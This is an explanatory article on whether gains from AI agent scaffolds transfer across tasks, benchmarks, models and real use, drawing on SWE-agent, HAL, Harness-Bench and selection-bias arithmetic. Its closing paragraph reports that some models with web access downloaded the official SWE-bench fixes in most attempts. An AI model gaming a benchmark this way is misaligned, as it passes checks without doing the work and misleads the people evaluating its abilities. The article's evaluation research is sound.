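# Whether benchmark gains from AI agent scaffolds transfer to new tasks, new models and real use

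## What a scaffold is and what it means for its gains to transfer

A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns the model into an agent. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless other software puts it back into the input. The scaffold supplies prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic part. The model produces an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until something stops it.

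Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for success. A new scaffold can raise a benchmark score by many points without any change to the model. Researchers disagree about whether such gains carry over to other tasks, other models and ordinary use, or only reflect fitting the scaffold to one benchmark.

Many recent papers use "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some authors separate the two, using "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the code that executes it, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the running code keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list. "Harness" also has an older meaning in machine learning, where it refers to an evaluation suite, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. The coding benchmark SWE-bench calls its own test-running software a harness.

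### One coding task, from issue to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes complete logs of its agent working on bugs from open-source projects. One of the bugs is in pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint can warn about comments that start with chosen tags. A user had set the tags to "YES" and "???", but pylint reported only "YES".

Before the model responds, the scaffold writes a system prompt that describes the available commands and sets the response format. It can add a demonstration, which is the full log of a successful run. Then it adds the text of the issue and some general advice. The model's first response was a short passage of reasoning and one command, to create a test file. The scaffold ran the command inside a container (a sealed-off copy of the project) and put the output into the next input, which completed one turn of the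 agent loop. If a response is malformed, the scaffold returns an error message and prompts the model to try again.

Over the next two turns the model wrote two sample comments into the file and ran pylint on them, which reproduced the bug. It then searched the project for "--notes", the name of the faulty option. The scaffold's search command passes the search term to grep, a standard Unix tool, which interpreted the dashes as the start of one of its own options. A second try failed in the same way. A search for plain "notes" returned 24 matches sorted by file, nine of them in the file that held the bug. Although the run succeeded, the scaffold's handling of dashes wasted two turns.

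The file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time, and the edit command replaces a range of lines by number. The scaffold runs a syntax checker on every edit, and if an edit breaks the code, the scaffold undoes it and sends back an explanation. In this case the edit loosened a search pattern that had required each tag to end at a word boundary, which a row of question marks does not have. The scaffold also manages context throughout by shrinking every output older than the last five to a single line, so that old file contents do not fill the model's limited input.

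The model ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and issued the submit command. The scaffold then gathered the edits into a patch. A run also ends if it exceeds the $4 limit that Yang and colleagues set for each task, in which case the scaffold submits whatever edits exist.

The benchmark, not the scaffold, then runs the project's tests to determine whether the patch counts as a solution. This patch passed, but Yang and colleagues note that it behaves slightly differently from the maintainers' patch and may have side effects that the tests do not catch.

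*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six jobs. All six appear in the pylint run: observation (the file viewer), context (the prompt and the shortening of old outputs), the control loop, action (the search and edit commands), stored state (the history and the files) and verification (the syntax checker).

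Other scaffolds do these jobs very differently. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. The group behind SWE-agent later removed nearly all of that scaffold's special tools in mini-swe-agent. The project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, describes an agent of about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is the ordinary command line.

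### Scores and scaffold gains

An agent's benchmark score depends on at least three things, so it helps to write it as S(model, scaffold, tasks). The scaffold gain is the difference between two such scores when only the scaffold changes:

gain = S(M, B, T) − S(M, A, T)

Here M is the model, T the set of tasks, A the baseline scaffold and B the new one. A scaffold's gain is hard to interpret without knowing A. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with their scaffold and 11.0% with only a command line, a gain of 7.0 points. Without a demonstration in its prompt, the command-line baseline drops to 7.3%, and the gain becomes 10.7 points. The paper uses the larger gain in its introduction, but the 64% relative increase in its results section is based on the smaller one.

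Four benchmarks come up again and again in this debate:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks, each a real issue from an open-source Python project, that human reviewers judged to be fair and solvable.
- Terminal-Bench sets practical jobs that the agent does by typing commands into a terminal.
- GAIA asks questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each question has one short answer that a program can check.
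- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles. In its first two versions the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and in ARC-AGI-3 the agent plays small games whose rules it has to discover.

Public leaderboards for such benchmarks list agents that differ in both model and scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard held 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds at the time of data collection. The difference between two agents' scores is a scaffold gain only if both use the same model with the same settings.

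Most scores are pass@1, the average chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with five independent attempts per task, the first agent's pass@5 is about 97% and the second's is 50%. A scaffold that made the first agent solve every task on every attempt would double its pass@1 but raise its pass@5 by only about three percentage points.

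### Four tests of transfer

A gain transfers if it persists, without further tuning, in a setting the developers did not build the scaffold for. There are four kinds of such settings, and the SWE-agent paper's results differ across them.

Held-out tasks are tasks from the same benchmark that the developers never used to design, tune or select the scaffold. Yang and colleagues tuned their scaffold on SWE-bench's development split and reported results on its test tasks, so the 7-point gain was measured on held-out tasks.

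Transfer to another benchmark is harder, because the format, the tools and the kind of work can all change. SWE-agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 87.7% on the Python part of HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging problems. The nearest comparison in the paper is a score of 47.0% for GPT-4 without SWE-agent, taken from other researchers. GPT-4 is an older model than GPT-4 Turbo, so the difference combines the effects of the scaffold and the change of model.

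To test transfer to another model, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, which scored 13.0% on the Lite tasks, and they called the interface portable. They did not run Claude 3 Opus with only a command line, so their result shows that the scaffold works with a second model but not how much of the gain transferred.

None of their experiments cover real use, which has no fixed task list and often no automatic check. A maintainer who reads the pylint patch will care about the side effects that the tests missed.

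The invented percentages below show how one scaffold can pass some of these tests and fail others. The scaffold's developers tuned it on part of benchmark X with model M.

| Setting | Plain scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Gain | Share of the gain retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, tuning tasks, model M | 40 | 60 | 20 | – |
| X, held-out tasks, model M | 40 | 56 | 16 | 80% |
| Benchmark Y, model M | 30 | 32 | 2 | 10% |
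| X, held-out tasks, model N | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0% |
| Users' own requests, model M | 25 | 30 | 5 | 25% |

A prompt full of advice about the kind of project in X could produce the results in the first three rows. With model N, the tuned scaffold's score rises from 56 to 65, but the plain scaffold does equally well, so the rise is not evidence that the tuned scaffold's gain transferred. A scaffold that catches syntax errors could show the opposite pattern. It might gain 10 points on X and 9 on Y with model M, but nothing with a model that rarely makes such errors.

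Developers can run the held-out test only if the benchmark sets aside material they haven't worked with. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that the more general an agent claims to be, the more this material should differ from what its developers used. It calls for new samples for an agent with one narrow task, new tasks for an agent that should handle any job in a field, and new fields for a fully general agent. Of the 17 agent benchmarks it surveyed, five had or planned a suitable held-out set. Only one of the eight that covered a whole field, such as web browsing, did.

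### The share of the gain retained

The last column of the table shows the gain in the new setting divided by the gain in the setting where the developers tuned the scaffold. This ratio lets readers compare gains of different sizes, but it is misleading when the new setting leaves little room for improvement.

For example, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares a general agent with one specialized for ARC-AGI-3 on that benchmark's 25 public games, where the score rewards finishing levels in few actions. With GPT-5.5 at "high" effort, the general agent scored 27.6% and the specialized agent 53.2%, a gain of 25.6 points. With the stronger GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, the scores were 89.6% and 97.9%, a gain of 8.3 points. The specialized scaffold therefore retained 32% of its gain when moved to the stronger model. But the general agent was already within 10.4 points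 of a perfect score with that model, so even a flawless scaffold would have retained only 41%. The specialized scaffold closed 35% of the gap between the general agent's score and 100% with GPT-5.5, and 79% with GPT-5.6-sol.

That second measure can be misleading because the last few points on a benchmark may depend on the hardest tasks or on faulty ones. A tiny original gain also makes the ratio unreliable. If the gain is one point and chance alone can move a score by that much, the ratio can take almost any value. The four scores used to calculate the ratio are therefore more informative than the ratio itself.

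### Latent ability or a fitted evaluation

Some writers explain scaffold gains as "unhobbling", meaning that the model already has the ability and a good scaffold helps the model use it. Yang and colleagues similarly write that "a bad interface undermines model performance". When they removed SWE-agent's edit command, which contains nothing about any particular bug, its score on the Lite tasks fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Adding tools did not always help, though. The agent scored 12.0% with a search tool that showed results one at a time, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

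On the other reading, developers have built the scaffold to score well on one evaluation. *AI Agents That Matter* gives the example of STeP, which at the time led the leaderboard for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For instance, the agent reached a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a set ending to the web address. That procedure would fail if the site changed its address format, and none of the procedures would apply on an unfamiliar site.

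STeP's gain was still real, because the agent did complete those tasks, and its developers had set out to handle fixed tasks known in advance. That narrow gain may be all someone needs to automate the same few web chores every day. But the 35.8% score is not a reliable forecast of how the agent would perform on the rest of the web.

Scaffolding with no benchmark-specific content can also help on some kinds of task and not others. Rodionov changed one instruction in his general agent, telling it to stop and report whenever it was unsure instead of working until it had finished. Whenever the agent stopped, a script told it to continue. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points with all four combinations of model and effort setting. They also rose in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinth games that he had not used to choose the instruction. On the 89 tasks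 of Terminal-Bench 2.1, scores changed by −1.5 to +2.3 points, equivalent to one or two tasks. The agent also used more computation on both sets of games, so Rodionov's experiments cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the extra work.

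## Why scaffold gains might or might not carry over

The idea of unhobbling, or removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, gives a reason to expect scaffold gains to transfer. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay that forecasts AI progress, compares early language models to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people do much better when they can work through the steps on paper, and so did models once users prompted them to write out their reasoning.

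A model that cannot run code, keep notes or revisit its mistakes is at a disadvantage on almost any long task. A scaffold that removes such a limit should help wherever the limit was holding the model back. Aschenbrenner thought models were still badly hobbled in 2024 because they had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and could not work independently on a project for a week.

His examples show large gains. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with a scaffold outscored GPT-4 without one. On SWE-bench, he reports about 2% for GPT-4 alone and 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. On tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4's score rose from 5% to nearly 40%.

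None of these examples tests transfer, since each concerns a single set of tasks. The METR figures also mix scaffolding with training. The rise from 5% to 20% came from the extra training GPT-4 received before release, and the rest of the gain came from further training, tools and scaffolding together. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect general gains but does not measure them. That reason applies only to scaffolds that remove a general limit, such as a tool for running code, and not to STeP's fixed procedures for the websites in WebArena.

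### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale. Ten points on a maths benchmark and ten points on a coding benchmark are hard to compare, so they asked how much more computation developers would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

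1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers rather than running experiments. Their main scaffolding example is LATS, an agent that tries several actions at each step, scores the results and explores the most promising branches. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, according to outside estimates, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 10. Aschenbrenner's HumanEval example is the same LATS result, so it is not separate evidence.

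Their other estimate for LATS is much larger but much less reliable. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with plain prompting, which suggests that a tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points. LATS scored 71, compared with 32 for ReAct, a simpler agent. The 39-point difference then corresponds to 39/15 = 2.6 tenfold increases, or about 400 times as much training computation (10^2.6). Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it relies on a line through two points. It also applies a slope measured with plain prompting to a difference between two agents.

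LATS also uses a lot of computation. On HumanEval it generates five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each, so it can use about 80 times the computation of a single answer. Aschenbrenner cites a result for the board game Hex in which about 16 times more computation during play had the same effect as ten times more training. LATS's gain on HumanEval might therefore come more from the extra computation than from the scaffold's design.

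Even an accurately measured gain on one benchmark does not show that an enhancement helps with other tasks. More training compute tends to raise scores on many kinds of task, whereas an enhancement with the same compute-equivalent gain may help with only one. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a compute-equivalent gain above 20 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. It had almost no gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

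The ratio also depends on how much benchmark scores rise with training computation. If a model trained with ten times the computation scores only one point higher, an enhancement that adds two points has a compute-equivalent gain of 100. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that favor their method. Many agent tasks have no C′ to estimate, because a bare model of any size cannot attempt them. For those tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another.

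### Fitting the scaffold to one benchmark

A developer who tunes a scaffold usually reads the logs of failed runs, changes something and keeps the change if the score rises. A higher score doesn't show whether the change helps with programming in general or only with the benchmark's 89 or 500 tasks. A benchmark's tasks often share a format, a set of installed programs and a style of automatic check, and a scaffold can exploit these features even if its developer didn't intend it to.

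Scaffold search makes the problem worse because a program can test many more changes than a person can. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for using a benchmark's tests to guide the search and then reporting the final score on the same benchmark. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers keep training and test data separate to avoid this.

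The best reason to expect gains to carry over is that a scaffold built for a benchmark need not contain anything specific to it. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that runs the same models under several scaffolds. They warn that the benchmark-specific scaffolds may be overfitted, but also note that many of them are quite general in design. Some patterns in a benchmark are also common in real work. For example, most software projects have tests, and running them before submitting a patch is good practice almost anywhere.

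A method can also be more general than the scaffold it produces. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic, as Davidson and colleagues point out, but developers can use the same approach to add tools for other fields. This isn't transfer in the sense used here, since someone has to build each new tool.

### Weaknesses that the next model lacks

A scaffold without benchmark-specific tricks can still stop helping when the model changes. For example, reminding a model to check its work adds nothing if it already does so, and could even hurt performance by forcing a capable model through unnecessary steps. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Agentic Harness Engineering* that the best scaffold differs from model to model and that developers have to readapt it for each new one.

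Rodionov also raises the possibility that stronger models will build their own useful procedures during a task. Aschenbrenner similarly suggested that a small amount of extra training might teach models to plan and correct their errors. If so, models would keep the ability that a scaffold uncovered, but that scaffold would no longer outperform the plain one.

Scaffold gains probably don't always shrink as models improve. Some limits lie outside the model. For example, training cannot give a model access to files that the surrounding software does not let it open. Stronger models may also make better use of a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from enhancements than smaller ones. For instance, step-by-step prompting helped large models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools.

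A model may also have an ability but not use it reliably. In Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 experiments, the general agent already had a written description of when to reset a game. He moved that decision into a script that reset the game whenever it ended, and told the model not to reset games itself. This closed roughly 34–60% of the gap between the general agent and the specialized one, even though the script gave the model no new information about the games. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but they present this as a personal view, not a result of their analysis.

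### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have often built their own knowledge of a problem into their systems over the past 70 years. This helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and one of two general methods that use more computation, search or learning, eventually overtakes the hand-built approach.

His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Most chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

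Sutton's essay does not discuss scaffolds, but its argument can be extended to them. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps that encodes how a person thinks bugs should be fixed. If Sutton's pattern holds, such a sequence will help for a while, but models with more training, or more computation to spend on each task, will eventually do better by choosing their own steps.

Sutton's pattern takes longer than a typical research project to appear, however, and he says built-in knowledge always helps at first. A company that needs a working agent this year can use that short-term gain. More importantly, many scaffolds are ways to use computation. LATS is a search procedure, and a loop that lets a model run code and try again gives it more chances to find an answer. Sutton recommends building in methods for discovery instead of the discoveries themselves, and a bare command line with a long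 time limit fits that description fairly well. His lesson is a much stronger argument against a scaffold's hand-written procedure than against its tools and loop.

If a scaffold helps mainly by using more computation, it is fairer to compare it with a simpler way of using the same amount. Wang and colleagues propose two such baselines that leave the existing scaffold unchanged. One is to make several independent attempts at a task and pick one, and the other is to have the model revise its previous attempt. A gain that disappears against these baselines might still transfer, but developers could get it without the new scaffold.

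### Choosing the best of ten versions

Part of a reported gain may not exist even on the tasks where the developers measured it. Agents do not behave identically on every run, so scores vary by chance, and a developer who tests many versions and keeps the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a search over scaffolds h with n tasks and m runs per task keeps the version with the highest value of

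R̄(h) = successful runs / (n × m)

Suppose a benchmark has 89 tasks. The agent always solves 50 of them, always fails 9 and has a 50% chance on each of the other 30. Its true score is (50 + 15)/89, or 73.0%. A developer tests ten versions of the scaffold with two runs per task, and none of the changes has a real effect.

The 59 tasks with certain outcomes add no variation. A single run of a coin-flip task has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging two runs halves this to 0.125. The 30 coin-flip tasks have a total variance of 30 × 0.125 = 3.75, which is a standard deviation of about 1.94 tasks. Dividing by all 89 tasks gives a standard error of 2.18 percentage points for each version's score.

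If the ten scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of them lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The expected bias is therefore

1.54 × 2.18 ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The developer can expect to report about 76.4% for a scaffold whose true score is 73.0%, a bias of about 3.4 points. The bias would be about 5.5 points with 100 versions, and about 1.7 points with ten versions and eight runs per task. It is smaller when one version is much better than the rest, because that version will usually score highest even without luck.

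The example follows the design used by Lin and colleagues, who ran ten rounds of scaffold search on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with at least two runs per task, and kept the version with the best pass@1. They reported a gain of 7.3 points over the starting scaffold. Under the assumptions above, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 6% of the time, so selection bias probably does not account for all of it. However, the number of coin-flip tasks, 30, is invented, and the bias would be larger if there were more of them.

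Running the winning version again on the same tasks removes the bias from lucky runs, because the new runs were not used to choose it. It does not remove the effect of fitting the scaffold to those tasks, which only held-out tasks can reveal. Selection bias can also make good transfer look poor. Suppose all ten versions are 4 points better than the baseline, on these tasks and everywhere else. The best of them will appear to gain about 7.4 points in the runs used to select it and 4 points in any new setting, so it will seem to keep only 54% of its gain even though its true gain is the same in both.

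### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments can hold for the same scaffold, because it can contain a useful tool, a benchmark-specific trick and a reminder that the next model won't need. But the arguments differ on where a gain should shrink.

| Argument | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Another benchmark | A stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unhobbling | Gain persists | Gain persists where the same limit applies | Gain persists unless training has removed the limit |
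| Fitting to one benchmark | Gain shrinks if it depends on particular tasks | Most of the gain disappears | Gain may persist on the original benchmark |
| Compensating for weaknesses | Gain persists | Gain persists where the weakness matters | Gain shrinks or becomes a loss |
| The bitter lesson | Gain persists for now | Gain persists where the procedure suits the work | Simpler scaffolds with more computation catch up |
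| Selection bias | Gain falls by the size of the bias | Same fall | Same fall |

A gain that shrinks with a stronger model fits three of the five rows, so that result alone can't show which one is correct. A more direct test of the bitter lesson is to keep the model fixed and give a simple scaffold as much computation as the elaborate one. If the simple scaffold then does as well, the hand-built procedure added little beyond the computation it used.

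Real use is the clearest test of whether a scaffold has removed a general limit on the model ("unhobbling") or has been fitted to the benchmark. Held-out tasks usually have the same format and automatic check as the tasks used for tuning, so a scaffold that exploits either can do well on them and still fail with users. If the scaffold has removed a general limit, users whose work runs into that limit should also see a gain.

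## Comparisons of several scaffolds on the same models

If a developer tests a scaffold with only one model, any gain may be specific to that model. Researchers can check by running every model with every scaffold on the same tasks, which statisticians call a crossed design. A scaffold that adds about the same number of points to every model will probably help a new model too. If it helps some models and hurts others, a gain with one model is weak evidence that it will help another.

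Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, running each combination of scaffold and model twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold did not compress the context or retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold did both and gave the model shorter tool descriptions. The full scaffold also checked every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

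| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

### Model effect, scaffold effect and interaction

Each score in such a grid is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

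A model's effect is its average score minus the overall average, and a scaffold's effect is calculated the same way. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and the score predicted by adding both effects to the overall average. GLM-5.1 is 0.1 points above the overall average and the full scaffold is 5.1 points above it, which gives a predicted score of about 63.2. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is +2.3 points, meaning that GLM-5.1 did slightly better with the full scaffold than their separate averages suggest.

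A model's gain from switching scaffolds is the difference between the two scaffold effects, which is the same for all models, plus the difference between its interactions with them, which is specific to that model. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 10.0 points on average, with 13.0 for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models.

When the effects are squared and averaged over the grid, the scaffold effect contributes 16.7 squared points to the variation in scores, the model effect 0.6 and the interaction 1.8. Zhang and colleagues instead report that scores vary 7.8 times as much across scaffolds as across models, counting the interaction in both the scaffold variation and the model variation.

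That ratio depends on what they chose to compare. They picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and three deliberately different scaffolds, and they do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also count six out of nine possible cases in which two models swapped places when the scaffold changed. Three of the six depend on a difference of half a point, which is one solved attempt out of 200.

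### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest public collection of such comparisons is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a shared system for running agents and 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost about $40,000. They used nine models, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.1, which cost 150 times as much per word of input. The nine benchmarks cover four kinds of work:

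- Web navigation: Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA.
- Programming: USACO, a set of competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified.
- Science: CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode.
- Customer service: TAU-bench Airline.

Most benchmarks in the HAL paper have a single scaffold, usually one that other researchers had built for that benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a generalist scaffold, with the same prompts and tools for every benchmark, and compared it with specialised scaffolds on two of them. On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialised CORE-Agent scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, each using one model at one level of reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the specialised SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of 12. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24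 comparisons.

Some differences between scaffolds were very large. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which GPT-5 solved 46% of the SWE-bench Verified Mini tasks with SWE-agent and 12% with the generalist scaffold. The gap was also 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold.

On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that which of two web scaffolds worked better depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The paper also reports a ninefold difference in cost for a two-point difference in accuracy, but that comparison is between GPT-5 with SeeAct ($171) and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use ($1,577), so it does not isolate the effect of the scaffold.

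Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for problems. They found that a specialised TAU-bench scaffold from the benchmark's official repository had benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt, so they discarded its results. Anyone who saw only the scores would have credited the scaffold with a gain it could not repeat on new tasks.

In three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. AssistantBench's instructions called for an empty answer when agents could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions called for a different format. Some models then returned an explanation, which counted as a wrong answer. A difference in scores between two scaffolds can therefore partly reflect how well each was connected to the benchmark.

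### Equal accuracy at a hundredth of the cost

Gundlach and colleagues analysed a larger set of results from HAL's public leaderboard, covering 18 models. For each scaffold, they plotted the best accuracy that any model reached at a given cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this saving with the effect of better algorithms, which they say cut the price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year. By that measure, the scaffold would be worth two years of progress. But their curves combine many models, and a specialised scaffold may let a cheap model match an expensive one, so the hundredfold saving need not apply to any single model.

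The effect of switching scaffolds differed between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, models were consistently more accurate and cost less to run with a scaffold that runs its own code and corrects the errors than with the generalist scaffold. On GAIA, Open Deep Research, a scaffold for web research, helped some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. Across the benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds had mixed effects about as often as uniform ones.

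They also measured how often two models keep their order when the scaffold changes, using Kendall's τ. It is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order, −1 when every pair swaps, and 0 when half do. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs kept their order, or (1 + 0.17)/2. Rankings on SciCode were much more stable. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best with CORE-Agent tended to do worse than others with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

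Gundlach and colleagues used regression to compare how much models and scaffolds influence benchmark scores. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run. These two factors explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of factors. They then added either the model or the scaffold. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do.

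This result depends heavily on the data and on how the regression treats them. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can give a specialised scaffold an effect that applies only to that benchmark. Each model, however, gets a single effect across all benchmarks, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at web research will look average. Holding cost fixed also removes some of the difference between models, because stronger models tend to cost more.

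Most comparisons use the generalist scaffold as the baseline, which is another limitation because a better generalist would shrink the gains of all the specialised scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this choice. They describe the analysis as a first pass, with Claude Opus producing and checking the plots under their guidance.

### General scaffolds compared with each other

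*General Agent Evaluation* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, covering software engineering, customer service, research and personal assistance. The architectures differ in how the model acts, for example by choosing from a list of tools, writing code or typing commands. The study uses Exgentic, which connects any general agent to any of the benchmarks without customising the agent, so every scaffold runs on every benchmark.

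Under these conditions, the choice of model affected scores much more than the architecture did. Changing the architecture still moved a single model's results by up to 12 percentage points. In a workshop version of *General Agent Evaluation*, which tested three models, the model accounted for 85 times as much variance as the architecture, and the largest swing from changing the architecture was 11 points.

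Variance is measured in squared units, so an 85-fold ratio of variances is about a ninefold ratio of typical differences. The ratio describes the whole set of results, so it is compatible with swings of 11 points in the most extreme case. Swings in opposite directions with different models also cancel out in a scaffold's average. Unlike the leading closed models, the open-weight models in the study repeatedly collapsed on particular architectures or benchmarks.

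The workshop version also found that general agents matched or beat the best published scores of specialised systems on more than half of the benchmarks. This seems to conflict with HAL, where the generalist scaffold usually did worse. But the published scores came from other models and settings, so they do not show how a specialised scaffold would have performed with the same model.

In a smaller study, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three general coding scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) using two models and 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffolds each solved between 48% and 50% of the tasks. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and the other two each solved 46%. The uncertainty range for that 8-point difference is 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists fewer solved tasks in some cases, which would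 make the largest gap 10 points.

The difference in computation appeared far larger. Vats and Golev counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. They report that OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which it neither edited a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose.

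The figure of 40 is doubtful, though. Goose's total with Qwen works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, and resending the instructions, tool descriptions and history every turn would normally take much more. Goose reported its total differently from the other scaffolds. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as one likely cause of the gap, but they consider the ratio robust.

### Harness-Bench

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that includes the same two scaffolds, found a much smaller difference in token use. It tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing a report from them. OpenCode used at most 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose with any model, and with two models it used fewer.

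Tasks in Harness-Bench have several parts, and an agent receives partial credit for each part it completes. Average scores differed between scaffolds by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Six of the seven scaffolds were best with at least one model, but none was best with all ten.

Most of Qwen's 39-point range comes from its results with Goose and with a scaffold called Nanobot. Qwen scored 65.1 with OpenCode but 25.9 with Goose, about 24 points below the score expected from Qwen's and Goose's averages. Yao and colleagues examined 261 of its runs with each scaffold. With Goose, Qwen tried to call nonexistent tools 69 times, and 68 of these calls were for a tool to read files. OpenCode has such a tool, but with Goose, models have to read text files through the command line, which the other models managed to do. When Qwen is excluded, Goose's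 average was only about one point below OpenCode's.

The average scores of stronger models depended less on the scaffold. This fits the argument that scaffolds often compensate for weaknesses that stronger models don't have. But the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 points across scaffolds for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

### Running the same scaffold twice

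Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of their differences are due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how large such chance differences are by repeating many of their runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. They blocked internet access because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

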